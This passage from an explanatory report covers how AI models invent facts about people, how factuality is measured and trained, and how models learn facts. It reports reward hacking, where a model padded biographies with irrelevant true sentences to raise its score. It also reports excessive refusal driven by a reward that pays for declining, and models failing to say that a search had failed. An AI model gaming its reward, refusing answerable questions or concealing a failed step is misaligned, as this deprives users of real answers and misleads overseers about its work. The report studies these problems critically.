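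Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from several kinds of text, including biographies, against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, because the claim was too vague or because no result confirmed the connection between its parts. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so many claims in that category may be true. But the 2.8% would be a poor estimate of how many claims are false, because there tends to be no page that contradicts an invented crime or prize, as in Holmen's case.

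The number of claims judged unsupported also depends on which sources the checker uses. Zhao and colleagues had people check 786 facts from biographies, using anything they could find on the internet. Automatic verdicts matched the human ones for 70% of the facts with FActScore, 84% with SAFE, and 89% with the researchers' own method, which uses both Wikipedia and Google. The researchers attribute FActScore's lower figure mainly to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page.

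Irrelevant claims cause the opposite problem, because they can raise a score. Min and colleagues' human checkers labelled such claims and counted them against the model, but the automatic version has no label for them, and neither does VeriScore. A model with no information about a particular garden designer can describe what garden designers do and receive credit for every sentence. Zhao and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in GPT-4o's answers, and because Song and colleagues had found that the check also removes good claims. That may be reasonable for GPT-4o, but the next study shows that it isn't for every model.

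Two scores called FActScore may not be comparable, because so many of these choices are open. *It's All Training* (2026), for instance, uses the prompt "What do you know about" for each of 500 subjects taken from Wikipedia, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Its scores can't be compared with ChatGPT's 58.3% to measure how far models have improved.

### Five training methods, tested again

Developers can also use an automated count of supported claims as a training reward. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which they describe as the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual.

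Three of the methods work on long answers. FLAME trains a model to prefer its own answers with higher factual precision. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and *FactAlign* (2024) evaluated the result with both SAFE and FActScore. FactGRPO lets the model reason before it answers and rewards it mainly with S / (1 + T), the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions. KnowRL gives some credit for declining to answer, and FAITH adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

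Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original set-up as closely as they could. None of the published results fully replicated.

- FLAME's gain in factuality held, though it was smaller. It beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The claim that this cost nothing in helpfulness did not hold.
- The FactAlign model that its developers released beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1. A version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without part of the original data mixture, lost 2.6 points.
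- KnowRL's released model raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%, as published. But that score leaves out refusals. The model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two.
- FactGRPO had reported a rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues measured a rise from 35.8% to 36.9%, after about a tenth of the original training. This run is too short to refute the published gain.
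- FAITH's gain in precision averaged 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the equivalent version in its paper, and the model never declined a question.

KnowRL's reward helps explain why a model might refuse so much. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two thirds. On difficult questions, a model therefore earns the most by always refusing. Several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% or more, although the run that most closely followed the published recipe did not.

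They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from 2024, and compared the results with the original model's. The tests included 495 biography prompts, scored with VeriScore. The table covers the 490 on which they compared every version.

| Version | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, irrelevant claims removed | F1@20, irrelevant claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
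| Original model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better overall than the original model, either on biographies or on the three other tests. Amatya and colleagues name two exceptions, both on biographies after they removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was significantly higher, but only because its biographies averaged about three words and less than one claim. FactGRPO's F1 rose by 0.017, but the gain was not statistically significant when they set K to 23 instead of 20. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO lost about 18.

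For every version that answered at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general factual prompts. About two fifths of the long biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer received 0.93 out of a possible 1 for the factual part of its reward. The drops in precision are probably somewhat overstated, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they reviewed.

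Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. The FactGRPO reward has this loophole, but their biography results don't show that training made the model use it more. The FactGRPO-trained model lost 4 points when they removed irrelevant claims, while the original model lost nearly 7.

The source of evidence affected measured precision more than any of the training methods that still produced full biographies. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to slightly above it. VeriScore's errors may also make the precision figures in the table too low. In an audit of 300 claims, where both human checkers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the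 claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

The study's result may not generalize, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the shared model, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and in some cases trained for much less time than the original developers. Larger models with full training might benefit more. The result is strongest as a warning about published gains, since a model can score higher by refusing, by answering in three words or by adding true sentences about something else, none of which helps a reader who wanted a biography.

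## PersonQA and later tests: how often current models invent answers

Most of the models in the biography studies are small or several years old. Most of the evidence on models on sale in late 2026 comes from short questions with one correct answer. A grader can sort the replies into right, wrong and declined, which is much easier than checking a biography. Even so, published "hallucination rates" for models from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to 94%, largely because testers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

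### PersonQA and the reasoning models of 2025

PersonQA is OpenAI's test of what its models know about people, with questions based on publicly available facts. In 2025 OpenAI used it to test two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. Its figures for the new models were 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*.

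OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the technical report released with the models, gives a different reason for each result. The smaller o4-mini has less knowledge of the world, and OpenAI expects such models to hallucinate more. The larger o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it produced both more true claims and more false ones than o1. OpenAI says this effect appears minor on SimpleQA, which isn't limited to questions about people.

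The card describes the hallucination rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated", so it is unclear whether the total includes questions the model declined. If it does, o3's rate could have doubled simply because it declined fewer questions. If the total includes only answered questions, o3's answers about people were twice as likely to be false as o1's.

### One set of answers, three error rates

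The effect of attempting more answers is clearer on SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 questions on subjects from science and geography to television. Kalai and colleagues later published OpenAI's results for o4-mini and a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

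| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

For every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than the newer model, and got two more right and 49 more wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of declining less often.

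Any of the last three rows could reasonably be called the "hallucination rate". Wrong answers as a share of all questions (26% for the newer model) give the chance that a question like these gets a false answer. Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers (54%) give the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one. The third figure, 33%, is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Someone reading a model's claim about a named person needs the second figure most, but testers publish it less often than the other two for current models.

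*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so a grader could mark a correct reply as a hallucination. Its replacement set has 1,000 filtered and corrected questions, and testers are supposed to run it without tools such as web search. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude both answered fewer than half of the original questions correctly. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported 70.2% on the corrected set for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card. The two question sets differ, so the rise is only a rough guide to progress.

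The same card gives a rare breakdown of how often a recent model declines. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of questions, unsure on 55.2%, and correct on the remaining third or so. Declining often does not show that a model is calibrated, though hugobowne describes this result as "well-calibrated". These figures also come from the developer.

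### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a larger test called AA-Omniscience. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, so it says more about factual recall in general than about people. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives a model one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The result is a net score between −100 and 100:

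net score = % right − % wrong

The hallucination rate uses a different total. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly. As the newsletter writer karozieminski points out, GPT-5.5's rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of its answers are false. The model answered 57% of all questions correctly and gave false answers to 37%, which is 86% of the remaining 43%.

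The table converts the published results of several models to shares of all questions. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the three measures together, the remaining figures are calculated from the formulas. The last column leaves out partly right answers. All the calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
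|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max), April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max), June 2026 | 65% | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), November 2026, revised test | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
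| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), November 2026, revised test | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

The published hallucination rate can be misleading, as Claude Haiku 4.5's results show. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) places it among the models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability" because its hallucination rate was only 26%. Yet its accuracy was so low that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5's hallucination rate was nearly twice as high, but it gave fewer wrong answers, both as a share of all questions and as a share of the answers it gave. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th on the hallucination measure, and the second ranking makes it look much less dependable than it was.

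Refusing to answer improves this score, as it does factual precision. Artificial Analysis reports that in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

These differences have led to a dispute about how a model's size affects its hallucination rate. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) argues that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and a rate of 28%. This comparison can't show that size caused the difference, because the two developers also trained their models differently. OpenAI, by contrast, blamed o4-mini's errors on its small size. Both explanations can be right, because a small model has more gaps in its knowledge but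 can still decline to fill them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that knows no Māori and can simply say so, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so the last two rows of the table aren't closely comparable with the others. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the results. Newer models may have been trained on the 600 original questions the company had made public, but across 86 models on the revised test, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

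On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis reports 66% accuracy for Opus 5.5 at a slightly lower setting than the one that scored 48, which suggests that Opus 5.5 was wrong on up to about 18% of questions. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. The extra correct answers might be worth the errors to someone who can check each answer, but Carbon's tendency to decline seems clearly better for a question about a stranger's criminal record.

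Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. That is true of recall, but most of the points Carbon lost were for questions it didn't answer. The article's headline also calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

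These results predate the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Errors in ordinary conversations

Benchmark questions are deliberately difficult, so models make errors on them much more often than in typical use. Developers also test their models on conversations, where the error rate depends on whether they count claims or responses. AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT use, with an AI model grading the responses. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response can contain many claims.

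Newer versions don't always do better. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1 Thinking made errors in 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses, up from 1.1% and 7.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It counted how many of Astra's responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates on this harder sample are much higher than in normal use.

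The comparison between the two models also favors the newer one, because OpenAI collected conversations in which its earlier models had failed. A new model that failed equally often, but on different questions, would still look better on this sample. The result is good evidence that Astra avoids many known errors, but weaker evidence about how often it makes new ones. An independent tester could check whether Astra makes fewer errors overall by running both models on a fresh sample of conversations.

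People who use ChatGPT for free get a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated it to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter. Zhao and colleagues had found that shorter biographies contain a smaller share of errors, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the increase in errors. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, so it's hard to tell whether users would notice the change.

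### What web search can and can't correct

Web search should prevent many of the wrong answers on these tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of what models remember, run without web access. The test uses only questions that are hard for models and whose answers are supported by Wikipedia. A model that could open the right article could look up the answer, such as a capital city or a scientist's year of birth.

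Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. They don't say how, but those models very likely looked up the answers, because seven months later Anthropic reported 70.2% for Mythos Preview without search on the corrected version. These scores come from different models and slightly different questions. None of the results in this section compares one current model with search on and off, so it is uncertain how much search helps.

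Search helps much less when the web has no answer or more than one. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, however well a model can search, because some information is unavailable and some questions are ambiguous. For example, a private person's date of birth may not be on any public page. A search for Jeffrey Battle may return pages about both men, and the safest response is to ask which one the user means. Bing's merged summary and PerplexityAI's biography of the wrong Estes date from 2023. The tests above don't report separate results for people who share a name, so they can't show how often current models still make such mistakes.

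A model can also make errors by wrongly connecting parts of a page it retrieves, as may have happened with the court reporter Martin Bernklau. SimpleQA and similar tests of memory can't detect this kind of error because they don't give the model a page.

Sometimes the search itself fails. To test whether its models disclose this, OpenAI gave them tasks that would normally require a search, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The text of the card gives only this ratio, so the rates could be 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%. The test resembles the Walters case, in which ChatGPT summarised a document it couldn't open. If a model disclosed the failed search, the reader would at least know that the answer came from the model's memory.

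## Models taught facts about invented countries and people

In the court cases, nobody could see what the training data contained about the people the models accused. Simon Thorne suggested that in the Bernklau case the model associated a reporter's name with the crimes printed near it, but this remained a guess. Researchers can test the idea by teaching a model invented facts, because they then know every training sentence that contains each fact. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) did this with twenty made-up countries.

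### Two ways to teach a capital city

Zhang and colleagues taught language models forty facts about twenty invented countries. Two facts cover each country, one naming its capital and the other naming the animal that the capital is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. The researchers taught these facts by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of texts. They used two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma with 7 billion.

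They wrote up the facts as narrative text and as referencing text. The narrative text states each fact outright in ten wordings, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria". The referencing text only refers to the facts indirectly. One kind of referencing passage assigns a colour to each of four cities, with green for Copperton, and ends by stating that the capital of Andoria is green. The other kind is a multiple-choice question with a letter as the answer. To predict "green" or "C", the model has to identify which of the four cities is the capital. The colours, the letters and the other three cities vary, so the model can't memorise them.

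Zhang and colleagues then measured what each text had taught, using two ratios of token probabilities. If h is the country, r the relation "capital city", t the right city and t′ another city chosen at random, then

comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

Suppose that after "The capital city of Andoria is", a model gives Copperton a probability of 80% and Northbridge 0.1%. The comparison ratio is 800, so the model has clearly linked Copperton with Andoria. If Copperton still gets 80% when the prompt ends in "is not", the negation ratio is 1, and the added word has not weakened the link even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence. If Copperton drops to 2%, the negation ratio is 40.

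After narrative training, the models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1, meaning the models were about as likely to name Copperton in a sentence denying the fact as in one asserting it. After referencing training, both ratios were high.

The same difference appeared when the models answered questions. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which was given five worked examples before each question.

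| Type of question | Example | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

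A tester who asked only direct questions would conclude that both versions had learned the facts equally well. The larger LLaMA did no better after narrative training, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on two-step questions.

The multiple-choice score of 98.8% deserves less weight than the others. Zhang and colleagues warn that it is meaningless if the model has trained on their multiple-choice passages, because its training then included practice for the test. The two-step questions resemble nothing in either text, so the gap between 92.5% and 38.8% on them is better evidence. Even 38.8% is far above the 5% expected from picking one of the twenty animals at random, so narrative training had taught the relation, though weakly, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

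Removing co-occurrence may not fully explain the improvement. Copperton appears in every referencing passage about the capital of Andoria, while the other three cities vary, so it is still the city that appears most often with Andoria over the whole text. The referencing text does stop the model from predicting the city's name directly from the country's. But it also makes the model use the fact to find something else, a colour or a letter, and this practice could itself help with two-step questions. The experiment changes both things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

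### Undoing the training one layer at a time

These models process text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. To find out where the new facts were stored, Zhang and colleagues reset each layer's parameters to their values from before fine-tuning, first from the bottom up and then from the top down, and recorded when accuracy fell.

After narrative training, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Resetting those layers did not affect multiple-choice accuracy, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. After referencing training, both kinds of accuracy depended on the lowest third. This suggests that the model had stored a link between words, which was good enough for direct questions, separately from a relation that it could also use elsewhere.

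If so, erasing the word links might let the model learn more of the facts. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. LLaMA 3 8B's score rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-step questions. But when they trained only the lowest third from the start, the scores barely changed, probably because the model then stored the word links there instead. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore not tied to particular layers.

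The benefits were smaller with real facts. Zhang and colleagues also used a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia, with questions that combine several of them. LLaMA 3 8B answered 61.3% of these questions correctly after training on ordinary statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text, a gap of 13 points compared with 54 for the invented countries. The model already answered 27.4% correctly before this training, so not all the facts were new to it.

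### Counting names in real training text

Fine-tuning on forty facts is very different from pretraining on much of the web. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in models whose pretraining text is public. The largest was GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. For facts such as people's places of birth, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer.

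When Kang and Choi asked GPT-J where Tim Mitchell was born, it answered London, although the right answer was Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. The model also gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died. His name appeared with Tokyo in 43 documents and with Kyoto in 14. Kang and Choi counted names, not individuals, so some of the 246 documents may be about another Tim Mitchell.

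In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For the rarest facts, the share was 95%, partly because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often when the right answer hardly ever does. The frequency of the wrong answers is better evidence of the bias. For the rarest facts, GPT-J's answer appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the right answer appeared in about 1%. Still, 62% of all failures need another explanation.

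Relying on co-occurrence usually gives the right answer, which helps explain why a model would learn to do it. Kang and Choi tried a rule that takes the possible answers to a type of question and always picks the one that appears most often with the subject. It was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, using software that tries to identify which person or place a name refers to. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. This gives one reason why Min and colleagues found so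 many more errors in biographies of obscure people.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test directly whether the documents affect accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document that contained the question–answer pairs for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents.

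That experiment shows that the documents matter, but not what the model learns from them. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Deleting all the counted documents removed both statements of the fact and text that merely mentioned the two names together. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented countries comes closer to separating the effects of each, though on a far smaller scale.

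Later work supports the link with frequency but complicates it. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited the documents in a model's training batches and repeated that part of the training. Adding documents in which the two names appeared together improved accuracy on the chosen facts and hardly affected others. The results also suggested that documents that didn't contain both names helped the model learn the fact. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and found that how often the subject and answer appeared together predicted correct answers about films and songs better than the popularity of either. This didn't hold for the birthplaces of basketball players, perhaps because players and birthplaces appear together too rarely for these models to learn from. The share of the subject's mentions that also included the answer mattered too. A model may therefore fail to learn where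 a famous player was born, even if he appears in thousands of match reports.

Popularity is easier to measure than co-occurrence because measuring it doesn't require access to the training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) therefore built a test called PopQA from Wikidata facts and recorded how popular each subject was. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), the test showed that models were worse at remembering facts about little-known subjects.

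Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated, by extending the trend in their BLOOM results, that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions competitively through size alone. That is thousands of times more than BLOOM has, and the estimate is rough because it extrapolates so far. Giving the model a relevant document when it answers was more promising.

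### Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model that can produce one name from another often can't do the reverse, which suggests that it hasn't learned only that the two names go together. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on facts about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

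When the training text gave the description first, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but produced the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never named the right person from the description. In that last test, the correct name was no more probable than the name of another invented celebrity.

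The models had learned which words follow which, a narrower pattern than which words appear together. Zhang and colleagues' narrative text used both orders, which may be why the model still answered 52.5% of the reversed questions about countries and cities.

GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real celebrities. Berglund and colleagues asked it in 2023 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but couldn't name her son. It named the child 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts was right. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower this figure. But Meta's first LLaMA base models, which had no such training,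 were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The problem largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in its input can name her son. The failure comes from what a model stores when it is trained on one order of words. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) points to the same cause. It found that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from ordinary next-token prediction, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions.

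The order of the question can therefore matter to someone checking a claim about a person. A model may correctly describe what Uriah Hawthorne composed but give an unrelated person's name when asked who composed it.

### A hundred thousand biographies

Wording and sentence order matter even when a model trains on invented people from the start. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half.

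In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on one biography per person, with its six sentences always in the same order, could recite the biographies but answered only 9.7% of questions about the people correctly. Accuracy rose above 96.6% when the training data had five differently worded biographies per person with the sentences shuffled, although these added no new facts.

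To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the text. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read the details as soon as it had processed the person's name. The details became readable at various points later in the text if the model had seen only one biography of each person. For example, if the birthplace always follows the date of birth, a model can predict "Princeton" from "October 2, 1996" without connecting Princeton to Anya Briar Forger.

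Similarly, if a person has only one page on the web, or many copies of one page, a model may have seen the right details and still be unable to retrieve them when a user asks about that person by name. When the model failed in the experiment, it gave a wrong date or university, because its fine-tuning examples always gave an answer.

Giving some of the people several varied biographies, as celebrities have in real text, also improved answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. This result fits the suspicion that Zhang and colleagues' referencing text worked partly by giving the model practice in using the facts.

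### Linking names "without truly understanding"

Kang and Choi write that a model may pick the word that appears most often with the subject "without truly understanding the meaning behind words". This fairly describes an answer such as London for Tim Mitchell, but it goes too far as a claim about what language models can learn. The LLaMA model that ignored the word "not" after narrative training took it into account after referencing training, with the same architecture and the same forty facts. The accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's models rose from 9.7% to over 96.6% when the wording varied.

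The evidence therefore supports a bias towards co-occurrence. Training strengthens whatever patterns lower the model's penalty, and a link between neighbouring words is enough to predict plain statements of a fact. Once the model predicts those statements almost perfectly, further training on them does little to teach it the relation itself. The tests in Zhang and colleagues' table show whether a model can use the relation in a new question, but they can't settle whether a model that passes them all "understands" what a capital is, since that depends on what one means by "understands".

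It is less certain how far the result extends to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, using forty facts, two styles of text and models from 2024. They suspect that learning facts efficiently is even harder in pretraining, when the model has less to build on. None of their facts concerned a person's role in an event, such as reporter, whistleblower or defendant, so the link to Bernklau and Hood is only an analogy.

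The models also had to answer immediately. A reasoning model could first write that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and then recall Copperton's animal. That would turn a two-step question into two direct ones, which the models trained on narratives answered perfectly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that writing out the steps doesn't solve the problem, but that work predates the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The researchers have published the invented facts, so anyone could repeat the experiment on a newer open model.

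### Confident answers about unseen people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and, during training, regularly tested it on 16,000 others who were not in the training data.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, for example what share of people had gone to each university. Its performance then stayed level for a long time, and this phase lasted longer when the data included more people. It learned which person had gone to which university only in the third phase.

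For a person it has never seen, a model does best by giving each university a probability equal to its overall share. If 100 universities are equally common, it should give each 1%, and its average penalty is then −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If it instead puts 90% on one university for no good reason and divides the rest equally, that university will be correct for one person in a hundred, and the average penalty rises to about 6.8. An average penalty above 4.6 on unseen people is therefore a sign of unjustified confidence, which Zucchet and colleagues call hallucination.

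The model began to produce confident false details about names that weren't in its training data at about the same time as it learned to connect the names in that data with details.

The model would have named wrong universities before that point too, as with the obscure chemist's birth year, but its probabilities reflected how little information it had. In the third phase they no longer did. A model can therefore become less calibrated about people who weren't in its training data while it becomes more accurate about those who were.

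The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so token probability could help to tell true details from invented ones. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this gap in confidence might narrow if a model of the same size had to store more people, because their names would be harder to tell apart internally. They didn't test this, and they leave open which known people's details the model gives to a new name.

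The main model had only 44 million parameters, was trained entirely on biographies, and had no way to decline to answer. The experiment shows that learning true facts can produce false confidence, even without errors in the data or rewards for guessing, but it can't show how many of a commercial chatbot's invented facts arise this way.

### Adding new people after pretraining

Fine-tuning a model to fill such gaps can reduce its accuracy on facts it learned earlier. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its accuracy on the original 64,000 collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

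Fine-tuning hardly changed how the model processed names, so it probably damaged the stored facts themselves. Zucchet and colleagues got similar behaviour from a much simpler network that only matched keys to values, which supports this explanation.

Further training worked much better on people who had already appeared in pretraining. In another run, 8,000 celebrities appeared often in pretraining and 120,000 other people appeared rarely. Fine-tuning on the rare group raised accuracy on it from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse. Facts about a person are apparently easier to add when the model has already been trained on some facts about them.

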